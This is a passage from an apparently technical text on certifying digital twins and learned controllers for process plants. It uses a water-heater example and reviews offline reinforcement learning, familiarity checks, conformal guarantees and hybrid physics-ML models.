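In shadow mode, the new controller computes actions from live plant data, and the computer logs these proposals without applying them. The old controller or the operators continue to run the plant. This catches many problems, such as a sensor wired to the wrong input, a missing reading that makes the software stop, or proposals outside the valve's range. It also shows how often and by how much the proposals differ from the actions taken.

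Disagreement can be very informative to someone who knows the process. The integral controller tuned on the wrong-sign twin would add about 0.0045 kg/s *more* steam whenever the outlet was 1 K too warm. An operator would notice this within minutes, even though the controller had passed its test on the twin. The log only draws attention to the error, and the operator needs knowledge of the process to recognize it.

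The log doesn't show how the plant would have behaved under the new controller. Given the same inlet temperatures, heaters A and B from the two-plants argument would produce identical logs under the old controller. On both logs, the new controller, u = −1.6y, would always give exactly twice the old correction, yet one of the heaters would run away under that controller. The old controller also keeps returning the plant to familiar conditions, so the new one is never tested on the states that its own actions would create. A month of agreement with the operators is therefore evidence mainly about ordinary days.

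Advisory use goes further because operators can act on the proposals. Simethy and colleagues recommend it for their twin before anyone considers automatic control. The historian then contains outcomes, but only for proposals that an operator found plausible, which are probably the safer ones.

### Choosing an acceptance set

An acceptance set is recorded data that engineers reserve for the final decision. They should choose it before any training starts, by a written rule, and in whole weeks or months with gaps at the edges. Otherwise it is tempting to leave out odd-looking periods, which may be the ones that matter.

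Neither the team that builds the twin nor the team that trains the controller should see the held-out data, so someone outside both teams should keep it. Each time a team revises its model after a failed test, it learns something about the test data, and a twin that passes on the tenth attempt has partly been selected for passing. The certificate should therefore include the number of attempts.

The held-out set should also contain as many upsets and changes of operating policy as the plant can spare from training. Engineers should score these separately, because a few hours of upset barely affect an average over a year. If the plant has recorded only one failure of a certain pump, engineers can use it for training or for testing, so the twin will be either untrained or untested on that failure. Having few upsets to test on also limits what engineers can conclude. A twin that predicts ten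 independent upsets correctly could still fail on up to about a quarter of such upsets, at 95 percent confidence.

Many plants have retuned their controllers at some point, and the weeks around such a change are the most valuable data to hold out. The water heater has run on u = −0.8y throughout, so its owner would have to change the controller on purpose to get such data.

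## Can the twin tell when a question is outside its data?

Without such data, the twin's prediction for an unfamiliar action may be wrong, but engineers may still be able to recognise the action as unfamiliar and withhold approval. The two-plants argument allows this because the historian's rows determine where the line u = −0.8y is, even though they don't determine how the water heater responds off it. A *familiarity check* uses those rows to test whether a queried state and action lie within the covered region.

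### Familiarity checks on the water heater

The simplest check compares each variable with its recorded range. Suppose the outlet is 2 K too warm and a controller proposes u = 1.6, which is 0.016 kg/s more steam than normal. Both values are within their recorded ranges, so the proposal passes. But the old controller always applied u = −1.6 when the outlet was 2 K too warm, so the proposal is 3.2 units from any input recorded at that temperature.

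A distance check in the joint space of temperature and steam flow catches this. A program can find recorded rows with a similar temperature and compare their steam flows with the proposed one, which gives the 3.2. It can also measure the straight-line distance to the nearest row at any temperature, which is 2.5 here. That figure depends on how the engineer scales kelvins against kilograms of steam. A density check estimates how common rows like the query are in the data and flags the query if the estimate is low.

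With 150 variables instead of two, distances are harder to interpret, so many methods compress the data first. An autoencoder is a neural network that reduces its input to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. A linear one fitted to the water heater's rows would need only one number, the position along the line. It would reconstruct y = 2, u = 1.6 as y = 0.44, u = −0.35, and the large error marks the point as unfamiliar. However, it would reconstruct y = 5, u = −4 perfectly because that point lies on the line. The range check would catch this point, since the outlet has never been more than 3 K too warm.

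Other checks examine the twin rather than the rows. Engineers can train several twins with different random starting weights or different samples of rows, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between their predictions as a warning. They can also add small random changes to one twin's inputs and measure how much its output varies. This sensitivity check doesn't help if the twin is linear, because a linear function is equally sensitive everywhere. At y = 2, the check gives the same result for u = 1.6 as for the recorded u = −1.6.

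### How an ensemble can agree and be wrong

If ten copies of the simplest twin of the simplified heater, y(t) = βu(t−1), were each fitted to a different tenth of the year, their gains would scatter around −1.11 with a standard deviation of about 0.004. The true gain is 0.5, so every copy would be wrong by about 1.61, some 400 times that standard deviation. Random noise differs between the ten samples and makes the copies disagree, but the controller's feedback biases all ten in the same way.

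A twin that also receives the last temperature looks more promising, because the rows determine only that a − 0.8c = 0.887 and leave the members free to differ. The prediction of any member that fits the rows is

$$\hat y = 0.887\,y + c\,(u + 0.8y).$$

On the recorded line, the bracketed term is zero, so all ensemble members agree. Off the line, their disagreement equals the distance from the line times the spread in c, so it can serve as a familiarity check.

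But the spread in c doesn't come from the data. If gradient descent starts each member from random weights, it adjusts them only until they fit the rows, and any remaining difference comes from the starting weights. Suppose these have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. At y = 2, u = 1.6, the members then predict an outlet 0.4 K too warm on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 K. The simplified heater's outlet would be 3.4 K too warm on average. Starting weights ten times larger would raise the standard deviation to 2.5 K, and the engineer would see the warning. A light penalty on large coefficients would pull every member to c = −0.43 and remove the disagreement.

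Neural networks in an ensemble can diverge from one another more than fits of this two-coefficient model can, and their disagreement is often a useful warning that the data do not determine the prediction. However, the networks may agree only because the engineers fitted them all in the same way.

### Pessimism during training

*Pessimistic* offline reinforcement learning builds such warnings into the training. MOReL, a 2020 method that Zhan and colleagues review, ends a simulated run when the ensemble's disagreement becomes large. Yu and colleagues' MOPO instead lowers the predicted reward r̂ of each simulated step:

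$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where u(s,a) here estimates the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty always covers the harm that the model's error can do, the penalised score is a lower bound on the controller's performance on the plant. Outside the covered region the data can't confirm this condition.

DeepThermal, a coal-boiler system that its developers later tried in power plants, uses two filters because a model can be accurate even where data are sparse, if the pattern is easy to learn. The first filter tests the model's sensitivity during training. It adds Gaussian noise to each simulated state and action, measures the variance of the predictions, and discards the step if the variance exceeds a chosen percentile of the values found on recorded data.

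A density filter then examines the remaining steps. It uses a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that also gives an approximate probability density p for each state and action. Steps above a threshold l keep their reward. Below it, the program replaces the reward r with

$$\frac{r}{1+\kappa\,(l-p)},$$

so the reward shrinks as the density falls, at a rate set by κ. (Dividing works as a penalty because DeepThermal defines its rewards as positive.)

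Zhan and colleagues tested this training method on D4RL, a set of simulated robot tasks with recorded data. The "medium" data come from one partly trained controller. The "mixed" data include everything recorded while a controller was learning, so they contain many different behaviors. MBPO trains in a fitted model without a penalty. Scores are averages over five random seeds, and higher is better.

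| Data set | Average of the data | MBPO | MOPO | Best method without a model | DeepThermal's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 3,953 | 3,234 | 4,972 | 5,370 | 5,970 |
| hopper-medium | 1,022 | 140 | 892 | 1,752 | 1,264 |
| walker2d-medium | 498 | 583 | 817 | 3,733 | 3,649 |
| halfcheetah-mixed | 2,301 | 5,593 | 6,313 | 5,419 | 5,790 |
| hopper-mixed | 471 | 1,601 | 2,177 | 689 | 2,100 |
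| walker2d-mixed | 358 | 1,019 | 1,791 | 1,161 | 1,947 |

These results are from 2021, and newer methods have since appeared. On hopper-medium, training in the model without precautions gave a controller far worse than the recorded one. The filters raised the score from 140 to 1,264, though two methods that use no model scored higher. On halfcheetah-mixed, MBPO more than doubled the data's average and came within 4 percent of the filtered method. Precautions mattered most when the data came from a single controller, as is the case in many plants.

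The best setting for the sensitivity threshold also depended on the data. The 70th percentile beat the 40th on the mixed halfcheetah data, but the 40th did better on the medium data. A boiler's owner has no true simulator for comparing thresholds this way.

HOFLON (2025) applies the check while the controller is running. At each step it chooses the action a that maximises

$$\hat Q(s,a) - \lambda_1\,\phi(s,a) - \lambda_2\,\lVert a - a_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2.$$

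Q̂ is the predicted future reward, φ is an autoencoder's squared reconstruction error, and the last term discourages abrupt changes from the previous action. In the simulated start-up of a polymer reactor, HOFLON's mean reward was 13,044, compared with 10,135 for the 100 runs in its training data and 10,583 for implicit Q-learning. A controller can stay near the record and still improve on it. But Durkin and colleagues generated those runs with randomly varied controller gains, so the record contained many combinations to choose from, whereas the water heater's contains one.

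Durkin and colleagues write that the penalty reduces but does not eliminate the risk of exploiting errors in Q̂. A heavier penalty can also suppress useful moves. They suggest trials in shadow mode, but consider how to decide statistically when a proposal is too far off an open research problem.

An alternative to refusing an unfamiliar action is to correct it. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, a fitted network estimates the cost of each action, and a program moves the controller's proposal towards lower cost. The estimated cost is convex (bowl-shaped) in the action, so the correction can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest estimated cost. Convexity reduced accuracy, with an R² of 0.73 on one test set compared with 0.99 for an ordinary network. The estimates also come from the same recorded data, so where those data are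 missing, the action with the lowest estimated cost may be the wrong one.

### A twin that checks its own approvals

*Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) studies how operating plans for wastewater treatment plants are approved. These plants use a lot of energy to blow air into their tanks. Blowing less air saves money but can increase emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas about 265 times as potent as carbon dioxide. An operator proposes a plan, the twin simulates it, and a program decides whether to trust the result.

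The program first computes a familiarity score. It finds the ten most similar situations among 64 calibration windows, which are recorded stretches kept out of training. It then combines the average distance to those situations with the average distance between the proposed plan and what the plant did in them:

$$\sigma = 0.35\,\sigma_{\text{situation}} + 0.65\,\sigma_{\text{action}}.$$

A plan counts as familiar if σ is below the 90th percentile of the calibration scores. Comparing actions within similar situations is the right design for feedback data, and it would flag the proposed u = 1.6 on the water heater.

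Next comes a consistency test. The twin simulates the plan in one run and then again in segments, with up to three cuts where the controls or disturbances change most. A perfect simulator would give the same answer each time. If one version stays below the nitrous oxide limit and another exceeds it, the program reports the conflict. It can reach four decisions:

- *accept* a familiar plan that passes the consistency test;
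- *abstain* on an unfamiliar plan;
- *reopen* an unfamiliar plan whose scores look normal by the standards of the calibration data;
- return a *witness*, which rejects an apparently safe plan and names the cut that exposed the conflict.

In one example, the full run peaked at 0.0426, below the limit of 0.0465. With a cut at step 6, where the aeration changed, the peak was 0.0549, above the limit. The rejection was correct, because the mechanistic simulator that served as the true plant also exceeded the limit, at 0.0599.

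The program can't have run two of these rules as printed. A plan counts as unfamiliar when its familiarity score is above a threshold, but reopening it requires a score below that same threshold, so no plan could ever be reopened. The other rule would accept a familiar plan even if the twin predicts that it will break the limit. The reported results include reopened plans, so the program presumably used different rules.

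The main experiment used BSM2, a standard mechanistic simulator of a treatment plant, which can calculate what would happen under any plan. The twin approved 840 reduced-aeration plans, each 16 steps long, and 187 of them exceeded the limit in BSM2.

| Where the program cuts the run | False approvals stopped, of 187 | Safe approvals blocked, of 653 |
|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 0 | 0 |
| One cut at the midpoint | 20 | 9 |
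| Up to three cuts at random | 19 | 6 |
| Up to three cuts at the largest changes | 93 | 16 |
| Cuts chosen to strain the prediction most | 130 | 20 |

Cutting at the largest changes reduces the share of unsafe plans among the approvals from 22 to 13 percent. This improvement has little downside, but 13 percent is still too high to certify anything. The comparison doesn't include the familiarity score, so it doesn't show how many of the 187 the score alone would have stopped.

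The p-value of 2 × 10⁻²² that Simethy and colleagues report for 93 against 20 assumes the most favourable overlap between the two sets of stopped approvals, although they call it a worst case. The least favourable overlap gives about 2 × 10⁻¹², which would still be overwhelming evidence if the cases were independent. They probably aren't, since the 187 cases come from 16 random seeds and many may repeat the same scenarios.

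With 24-step plans, the same method stopped none of 194 false approvals, while the cuts chosen to strain the prediction stopped 48. Simethy and colleagues report this result and limit their claim to 16 steps.

The consistency test can also only find errors that make a twin contradict itself, so it would miss the wrong-sign heater twin, which gives the same answer however the run is divided. The tested twin builds on an earlier model by Simethy and colleagues, whose training already rewards agreement between whole and segmented runs, so a better-trained twin may be harder to catch. According to the wastewater study, an operator could evade the test with a plan that contains no large changes. A controller trained to move smoothly might produce such plans without anyone intending it.

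### The two real plants

For the Danish plants Avedøre and Agtrup, the program judged recorded plans before seeing their outcomes. The paper summarises the results as regret, a score that adds a chosen cost for each unsafe acceptance to a cost of 1 for each needless refusal. The scores published for three different costs, together with the acceptance rates, fit exactly these counts:

| Plant and rule | Unsafe plans accepted | Safe plans refused |
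|---|---|---|
| Avedøre, familiarity only | 17 of 64 | 0 |
| Avedøre, familiarity and consistency | 3 of 64 | 27 |
| Avedøre, with reopening | 3 of 64 | 27 |
| Agtrup, familiarity only | 2 of 24 | 2 |
| Agtrup, familiarity and consistency | 0 of 24 | 7 |
| Agtrup, with reopening | 0 of 24 | 5 |

At Avedøre, the extra test stopped 14 unsafe plans and refused 27 safe ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting an unsafe plan is at least about twice as bad as refusing a safe one, which it probably is. The abstract's 43.6 percent reduction in regret comes from these 88 windows, with an unsafe acceptance weighted four times as heavily as a refusal. Simethy and colleagues attribute the reduction to Agtrup, but Avedøre accounts for 29 of the 34 points. Reopening itself changed the decision on two plans.

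At both plants, the plans were ones the plant had actually followed, so the records show their outcomes but not what a different plan would have done. Only the BSM2 experiments had ground truth for other plans, and their "plant" was a simulator, without a real plant's faulty sensors and unmeasured changes.

Simethy and colleagues claim that rejecting unfamiliar actions is "necessary but insufficient". There is good evidence that it is insufficient. At Avedøre, the familiarity score let through 17 unsafe plans. In a small BSM2 test with three groups of scenarios, choosing the most familiar action was unsafe in all three groups, while choosing the action with the best prediction, without any filter, was unsafe in one. The familiar actions in that test happened to be the aggressive cuts in aeration.

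It is less clear that such rejection is necessary. At Agtrup, the program reopened two unfamiliar plans, and both were safe. In the three-group test, the full set of checks led to no unsafe choices but had a regret of 2.91, compared with 3.20 for refusing everything and 1.98 for using no filter. The checks removed most of the benefit the twin was supposed to deliver.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

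The wastewater paper claims "finite-sample coverage guarantees" from conformal methods, which turn past scores into a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose there are 64 calibration scores and one new score, and that all 65 are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score then has the same chance of landing in each of the 65 positions. If the threshold is the 59th smallest calibration score,

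$$P(\text{new score} \le \text{threshold}) = \tfrac{59}{65} \approx 0.91.$$

This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. However, the 91 percent is an average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 64 independent windows, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 83 to 97 percent. Simethy and colleagues acknowledge that their small calibration block makes the threshold uncertain.

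The calculation limits how often ordinary operation triggers a false alarm. It doesn't limit how often an approved plan is unsafe, because the scores don't measure safety. At Avedøre, the familiarity threshold was set for a 10 percent error rate, yet 27 percent of the windows were unsafe acceptances. Conformal risk control, which the paper cites, can limit the average of a chosen loss, but it needs calibration cases where that loss is known. The rule printed in the paper sets its thresholds using only the familiarity and disagreement scores.

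Exchangeability is the bigger obstacle for a learned controller. The calibration windows come from the old operating policy, and the new controller is meant to act differently, so its proposals don't come from the same distribution. Extensions of the method allow for a shift in conditions, but they generally need a limit on its size. That limit has to come from outside the data, as does the limit on how sharply the heater can respond to steam.

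### What a refusal is worth

Suppose a program on the water heater accepts the learned controller's proposal, u = −1.6y, only if it lies within 0.1 units of the recorded line, and otherwise applies the old controller's action. The proposal is always 0.8|y| from the line, so the learned controller acts only while the outlet is within 0.125 K of its set point. On heater B, where the learned controller alone would run away, a 0.1 K deviation would grow to less than 0.14 K before the old controller took over and reduced it.

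A familiarity check can protect a running plant even when an approval test has missed the problem, because the check receives the plant's actual temperature instead of the twin's prediction. The check also needs a safe fallback. Here the historian provides evidence for using the old controller, which produced every row of the historian's data.

On heater A, where the learned controller works, the same rule removes nearly all of its advantage, because the old controller still handles every deviation large enough to matter. Widening the tolerance to 1.6 units would let the learned controller act up to 2 K from the set point, but on heater B the outlet could then swing to 2.2 K, beyond the limit. The historian's data aren't enough to determine which tolerance is right.

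The cold spell on heaters A and C raises the same difficulty. The learned controller commands about 0.030 kg/s of extra steam, more than the highest value on record, so even the simple range check would reject the controller. That would be correct on heater C, where the controller would miss the 2 K limit, but a mistake on heater A, where it would meet the limit and the old controller doesn't. To find out which heater is in the plant, someone has to calculate how much steam its surface can condense, or open the valve further and measure.

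## Does building physics into the twin remove the blind spot?

An engineer can calculate how strongly steam warms the water without opening the historian. Condensing steam gives off about 2,100 kJ/kg, and warming 1 kg of water by 1 K takes 4.2 kJ. Both values come from laboratory measurements that have nothing to do with this plant. If no heat escapes, an extra 0.01 kg/s of steam warms a stream of 10 kg/s by

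$$\frac{0.01 \times 2100}{10 \times 4.2} = 0.5\ \text{K}.$$

The calculated gain of 0.5 is the simplified heater's true gain. A year of data gave −1.11 because the controller kept reacting to a slow disturbance. Errors in the inputs change the calculated gain only slightly. If a tenth of the heat escaped, the gain would be 0.45, and the variation in latent heat across common steam pressures moves it between about 0.48 and 0.54. The integral controller that passed in the wrong-sign twin would fail in a twin with a gain of 0.5.

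Physics gives the twin knowledge from outside the historian's data, which is the kind of knowledge that can defeat the two-plants argument. How much of the blind spot it removes depends on what the engineers still fit to that data.

### From a sign to a full balance

The simplest twin of the simplified heater predicts the outlet temperature from the last minute's steam flow. The table shows four ways of adding physics to this twin.

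| What the engineers build in | What they still fit to the historian | Resulting steam gain |
|---|---|---|
| A sign constraint: more steam never cools the water | The size of the effect | 0 |
| An energy balance with published constants | Only the disturbance | 0.5 |
| An energy balance with a fitted efficiency | The efficiency | −1.11, or 0 if the efficiency can't be negative |
| An energy balance plus an unrestricted learned correction | The correction | −1.11 |

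The sign constraint gives a gain of 0 because the squared error rises steadily as the gain moves away from −1.11, and 0 is the closest permitted value. This prevents engineers from tuning a controller backwards. But steam then has no effect in the twin, so every controller produces the same simulated temperatures and engineers can't use them to tell a good controller from a bad one. A minimum gain of, say, 0.3 would help more, but someone would have to get that number from a calculation like the one above.

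An energy balance can supply the equation that the rows lack. For heaters A and B, the next deviation is ay + cu + d. If the historian includes the inlet temperature, its rows give a − 0.8c = 0.3. The balance requires that a lasting change in steam eventually warm the outlet by 0.5 K per unit, so c/(1 − a) = 0.5. Solving the two equations gives a = 0.5 and c = 0.25, which are heater A's values, while heater B's values violate the balance.

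But a steady-state balance doesn't describe timing. On the simplified heater, without the inlet temperature, the rows give a − 0.8c = 0.887. Adding the same balance then gives a = 0.92 and c = 0.04. This twin has the correct final gain, but its steam takes about 12 minutes to deliver most of its effect, compared with one minute in the heater. Engineers who wanted to halve a deviation every minute would choose u = −10.4y in this twin. On the heater, that controller would multiply the deviation by −5.2 every minute.

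Adding more physics to the twin can remove the blind spot. An engineer can read the heater's volume off a drawing. If it holds 100 kg of well-mixed water and 10 kg/s flows through it, nearly all of the response arrives within a minute (ignoring the heat stored in the metal).

Fitting the physical parameters to historian data can undo the benefit of building in physics. Suppose the engineers write the balance as y(t) = 0.5ηu(t−1), where η is the share of the steam's heat that reaches the water. Least squares gives η = −2.2, which is impossible for a share, so the engineers can tell that something is wrong with the fit. They could not tell this from a neural network's weights. The balance also shows them that the inlet temperature is missing. If the historian includes it, they can fit η to the heat the water gained between inlet and outlet, and they get the correct value of 1.

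A learned correction needs similar care. If engineers keep the term 0.5u but let the correction also depend on the steam flow, least squares sets the correction to −1.61u and the total gain is −1.11 again. They can instead calculate the recorded disturbance, y(t) − 0.5u(t−1), and let the correction depend only on its previous value. The fit then correctly finds that 95 percent of the disturbance carries over from one minute to the next.

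### A network that cannot reverse the heating

*Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2021) builds a restriction of this kind into a neural network. The paper uses more than three years of data from an apartment in Dübendorf, Switzerland, to predict a bedroom's temperature over three days. An ordinary LSTM fitted the training data best, but it predicted higher temperatures with the cooling on than with the heating on. People heat in cold weather and cool in hot weather, so the data contain almost no examples of the reverse.

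Their alternative adds two parts, T = D + E. The network D receives sunshine and the time, but not the heating power. The other part is a simple heat balance:

$$E_{k+1} = E_k + h\,u_k - l\,(T_k - T^{\text{out}}_k) - n\,(T_k - T^{\text{room}}_k).$$

Here u is the heating power, T^out the outside temperature and T^room the temperature next door. The coefficients h, l and n set the strength of the heating and of the two heat losses. Cooling has its own coefficient in place of h. Working through the steps gives the effect of heating now on the temperature i steps later:

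$$\frac{\partial T_{k+i}}{\partial u_k} = h\,(1-l-n)^{i-1}.$$

This is positive whenever all three coefficients are positive and l + n is below 1, even for heating schedules that nobody has tried. The network can't change the sign, because heating power is not an input to the network.

The constraint did not reduce accuracy on new data. Over three training runs, the average validation loss was 1.78 × 10⁻³ for the constrained network and 2.17 × 10⁻³ for the LSTM, although the LSTM had a much lower training loss (0.76 × 10⁻³ against 1.91 × 10⁻³). When predicting three days ahead, the best constrained network was off by 0.88 °C on average, compared with 1.48 °C for a simple physical model, but the physical model was more accurate one hour ahead.

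These scores cover only heating that actually took place. Di Natale and colleagues also predicted the temperature with half the heating removed, but there is no measurement to check that prediction against. The equation guarantees the sign of the heating effect, but its size, h, comes from training on the same data. They set the starting value of h using a rule of thumb that full power warms the room by 1 °C in two hours, and found that training moved the coefficients only slowly from their starting values. The final values depended on the random seed, and unrealistic starting values could give a much worse model. The initial guess may therefore have contributed as much to h as the data did.

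Their follow-up, *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022), extends the design to several rooms and reports accuracy 17 to 35 percent better than other physically consistent methods. The wrong-sign heater twin shows that better accuracy doesn't establish the size of h either.

### Hybrid models outside their training data

Hybrid twins go further by keeping whole physical equations and using a neural network for the part whose equations are unknown. The idea is old in chemical engineering. In 1992, Psichogios and Ungar combined a partial physical model of a bioreactor with a neural network in *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*. In simulations, the hybrid predicted the reactor's behaviour outside the range of its training data better than a network alone.

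Two years later, *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks* (Thompson and Kramer, 1994) used a simple process model to determine the predictions where training data were missing, and a network to correct that model elsewhere. This division is sensible because a correction that fades outside the data leaves the predictions there to the process model. On the water heater, such a twin would revert to the energy balance for any query off the line u = −0.8y.

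In a recent comparison, the hybrid was much more accurate than fully learned models. In *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics*, Almanasreh, Mitsos and Cramer (2026) modelled a batch reactor that makes the plastic PMMA. Their hybrid kept the mass balances and the known reactions, and learned only the effective concentration of radicals, the reactive molecules that consume the monomer. With noisy data and operating conditions absent from the training set, its root-mean-square error was 0.013, compared with 0.31 for a network that learned all the dynamics in continuous time and 0.68 for one that predicted step by step.

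Almanasreh and colleagues generated the data with the same mechanistic model whose equations the hybrid model keeps, so the hybrid's physical part was correct by construction. The experiment shows how much correct physics can help, but not how often engineers have correct equations for a real plant.

Other studies support the same conclusion, but with smaller margins. *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026) compared an incomplete physical model, a data-driven model and a hybrid over 20 repetitions. The hybrid and the data-driven model performed about equally well under familiar conditions. All three models got worse under unfamiliar conditions, but the hybrid worsened least. The physical model alone had the largest errors, so including physics does not guarantee a better twin if too much of the physics is missing. *Scientific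 Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction* (2026) found that hybrid versions of three kinds of model behaved more steadily in sparsely sampled conditions at sea. That finding is based on inspecting plots, partly to see whether predictions followed the physically expected curve, which the hybrids had been built to do.

The most relevant test for certification is to optimise against the model and see what happens. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, 2026) does this with a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. An optimiser chose feed rates, gas recycling and reactor temperature to maximise profit. The simulated plant had one clear optimum, with a profit of about $293 per second.

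Dake and colleagues trained a black-box network and a hybrid model that contained the plant's true balances and learned only the two reaction rates. The inputs had been stepped up and down in the training data, which made the data richer than what most plant historians hold. Both models fitted the measurements accurately, and retraining from different random weights gave nearly the same predictions, so ensemble disagreement would have been a poor warning. But the optimiser found many false optima in the trained models. Operating the plant at the worst of them lost over 50 percent of the profit with the black-box model and close to 30 percent with the hybrid.

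The hybrid was therefore better but still unsafe to optimise against, even though its physical equations were exactly right. Small errors in the learned rates were enough to make it unsafe, partly because profit was only 7.4 percent of revenue, so a 30 percent loss of profit equals about 2 percent of revenue. Training also added error. Even with noise-free data, stochastic gradient training that started from weights giving the correct optimum drifted to weights giving a considerably worse one.

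Dake and colleagues recommend considering a data-driven model for a plant only after it has found the known optimum on a benchmark like theirs. This would test the modelling method but not the particular model that engineers later fit to their own plant's recorded data, because nobody knows the real plant's optimum.

### Where a hybrid model remains valid

A hybrid model's covered region can be larger than a black box's, because only the hybrid's learned parts need data. Kahrs and Marquardt worked out the consequences in the 2000s. Their German report *Bewertung und iterative Verbesserung von rigoros-empirischen Hybridmodellen*, on the research behind their 2007 paper, uses a simulated ethylene glycol plant. Three networks predict the reaction rates from the concentrations in the reactor, and physical equations describe the rest.

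The hybrid model's validity is tested with a convex hull around each network's training inputs, instead of around the operating conditions of the whole plant. All 50 training points came from a separator at 335 K. The model still predicted well at other separator temperatures, because physical equations describe the separator and the concentrations stayed inside the hulls. It did not extrapolate reliably to other feed rates and compositions, which took the concentrations outside the hulls.

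An optimiser constrained by the hulls moved the separator to 350 K and cut the feed by 29 percent, raising the yield from 42.8 to 47.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval ±0.5 points). A model updated with new measurements near that point gave a yield of 55.2 percent. A black-box model restricted to its own data could not have proposed the first move.

The same approach enlarges the region covered by the water heater's data. Suppose the historian includes the inlet temperature, and the twin uses the energy balance and fits only the share of steam that condenses, as a function of steam flow. The fitted part then needs data on steam flows but not on combinations of steam flow and outlet temperature. The historian has many rows with u = 1.6, so the query y = 2, u = 1.6 is now covered, although it was far from the recorded line. The learned controller, u = −1.6y, stays within the recorded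 steam flows as long as the outlet is within 1.5 K of its set point. In the cold spell it exceeds those flows, and the check would still flag it.

Kahrs and Marquardt warn that the hull test can mislead if the data have large gaps or if the inputs of different networks are strongly correlated, as is likely under feedback. They therefore also calculate confidence intervals. Both tests assume that the physical equations and their connections to the networks are correct. *Structured hybrid modelling*, the abstract of a talk at a Max Planck institute, similarly says that structured hybrid models extrapolate if their flowsheet matches the real structure of the process.

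### When the equations are wrong

A wrong equation gives wrong parameters, and more data make engineers more confident in them. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) show this with a machine whose output y depends on the effort x put into it. The model is y = βx. The real machine loses some effort to friction:

$$y = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}.$$

The true efficiency at low effort is 0.65. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) lists the fitted values of β for three ranges of data, with standard deviations in brackets.

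| Observations | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 observations in the highest range, the estimate is about 17 standard deviations from the true value. The model may still appear accurate on held-out data. With β = 0.565, its prediction is 4 percent too high at x = 4, the edge of the middle range, 13 percent too high at x = 6, and 74 percent too high at x = 20.

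Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then add a flexible statistical term for the difference between model and reality, much like a hybrid's learned correction. Predictions become accurate within the range of the data, but more data doesn't improve extrapolation. The efficiency β also remains uncertain however many observations there are, because for any value of β some correction makes the total fit. They recover the true efficiency only after specifying that the missing term, friction losses, starts at zero and grows with effort, which is realistic knowledge that again comes from outside the data.

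In a plant, the missing term could be scale building up on a heat exchanger, foam in a column or an unexpected side reaction. Heater C is an example, because its surface can't condense more than 0.024 kg/s of extra steam. A twin that uses the energy balance and assumes all the steam condenses would predict heater A's behaviour for both heaters, so a controller that fails on heater C would pass in the twin.

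A heat-transfer equation could reveal the ceiling, but it would have to be very precise. Suppose the normal steam flow is 1 kg/s, so that heater C can condense at most 1.024 kg/s. To keep the outlet within 2 K of its set point in the cold spell, it would need to condense 1.028 kg/s, only 0.4 percent more. Engineers rarely know a heat-transfer coefficient that well. Scale that reduced the coefficient by 1 percent would lower heater C's outlet in the cold spell from 2.2 to 2.7 K below the set point.

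Equations can also lose their independence from the plant's recorded data if engineers use that data to choose them. In *Automatically Learning Hybrid Digital Twins of Dynamical Systems*, Holt, Liu and van der Schaar (2024) use a language model to propose the equations of a hybrid twin, fit the parameters to recorded data and keep the versions with the lowest validation error. They report better generalisation than existing approaches. The proposals bring in outside knowledge, but they are still selected using recorded data, which on the water heater can favour the wrong-sign twin.

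### One simulator for training and approval

A purely mechanistic simulator can create a shared blind spot without any historian data, because a missing equation can hide a limit just as missing data can. If engineers train a controller in a simulator where all the steam condenses and then approve it in that simulator, neither step can reveal heater C's ceiling. The controller may even learn to rely on steam that the real heater can't condense.

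Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese supplier of control systems, describes a project at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia that appears to have used one simulator both to train and to test its controllers. Several reinforcement-learning agents now control the removal of acid gases there. An amine solution absorbs the gases, and steam drives them out so that the solution can be reused. Yokogawa built a simulator to train the agents and then evaluated their reliability. Engineer Live's *AI agency* calls the simulator "high-fidelity" and says the engineers also used it to test the agents' responses to disturbances. Neither account specifies whether the simulator was mechanistic or what data it was fitted to.

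After the simulator tests, Yokogawa introduced the agents at the real plant in three phases, connecting them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions remained in place. It reports initial reductions of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam use and about 5 percent in power use, along with steadier operation and fewer manual interventions. Because these results come from the real plant, they are much stronger evidence than a pass in the simulator. But Yokogawa is reporting on its own product and gives no baseline or measurement period, and a detailed evaluation is still under way. Lower average steam use also provides little evidence about rare events such as foaming, a familiar problem in amine columns.

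The German chemical company Evonik uses a simulator to generate training data for faster models. Evonik says its COMPAS project addresses a gap in historical data, which cover only a fraction of a plant's possible states. Engineers built a simulation from physical equations and laboratory data and validated it against operating data. They then simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained "grey-box" models to reproduce the results within seconds. The models recommend settings for plants in Marl and Antwerp, including a distillation column that separates 1-butene, a raw material for plastics.

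A million simulated scenarios fill the gaps between recorded conditions, but they all come from the same equations. If someone simulated the water heater this way, using only the energy balance, the training data would cover every combination of temperature and steam flow, including the cold spell. A familiarity check based on those data would pass the steam flow that the learned controller sets in that weather, although no plant had ever run at that flow and heater C couldn't condense it. The check has to use data recorded at the plant, or at least the range in which engineers have validated the simulation.

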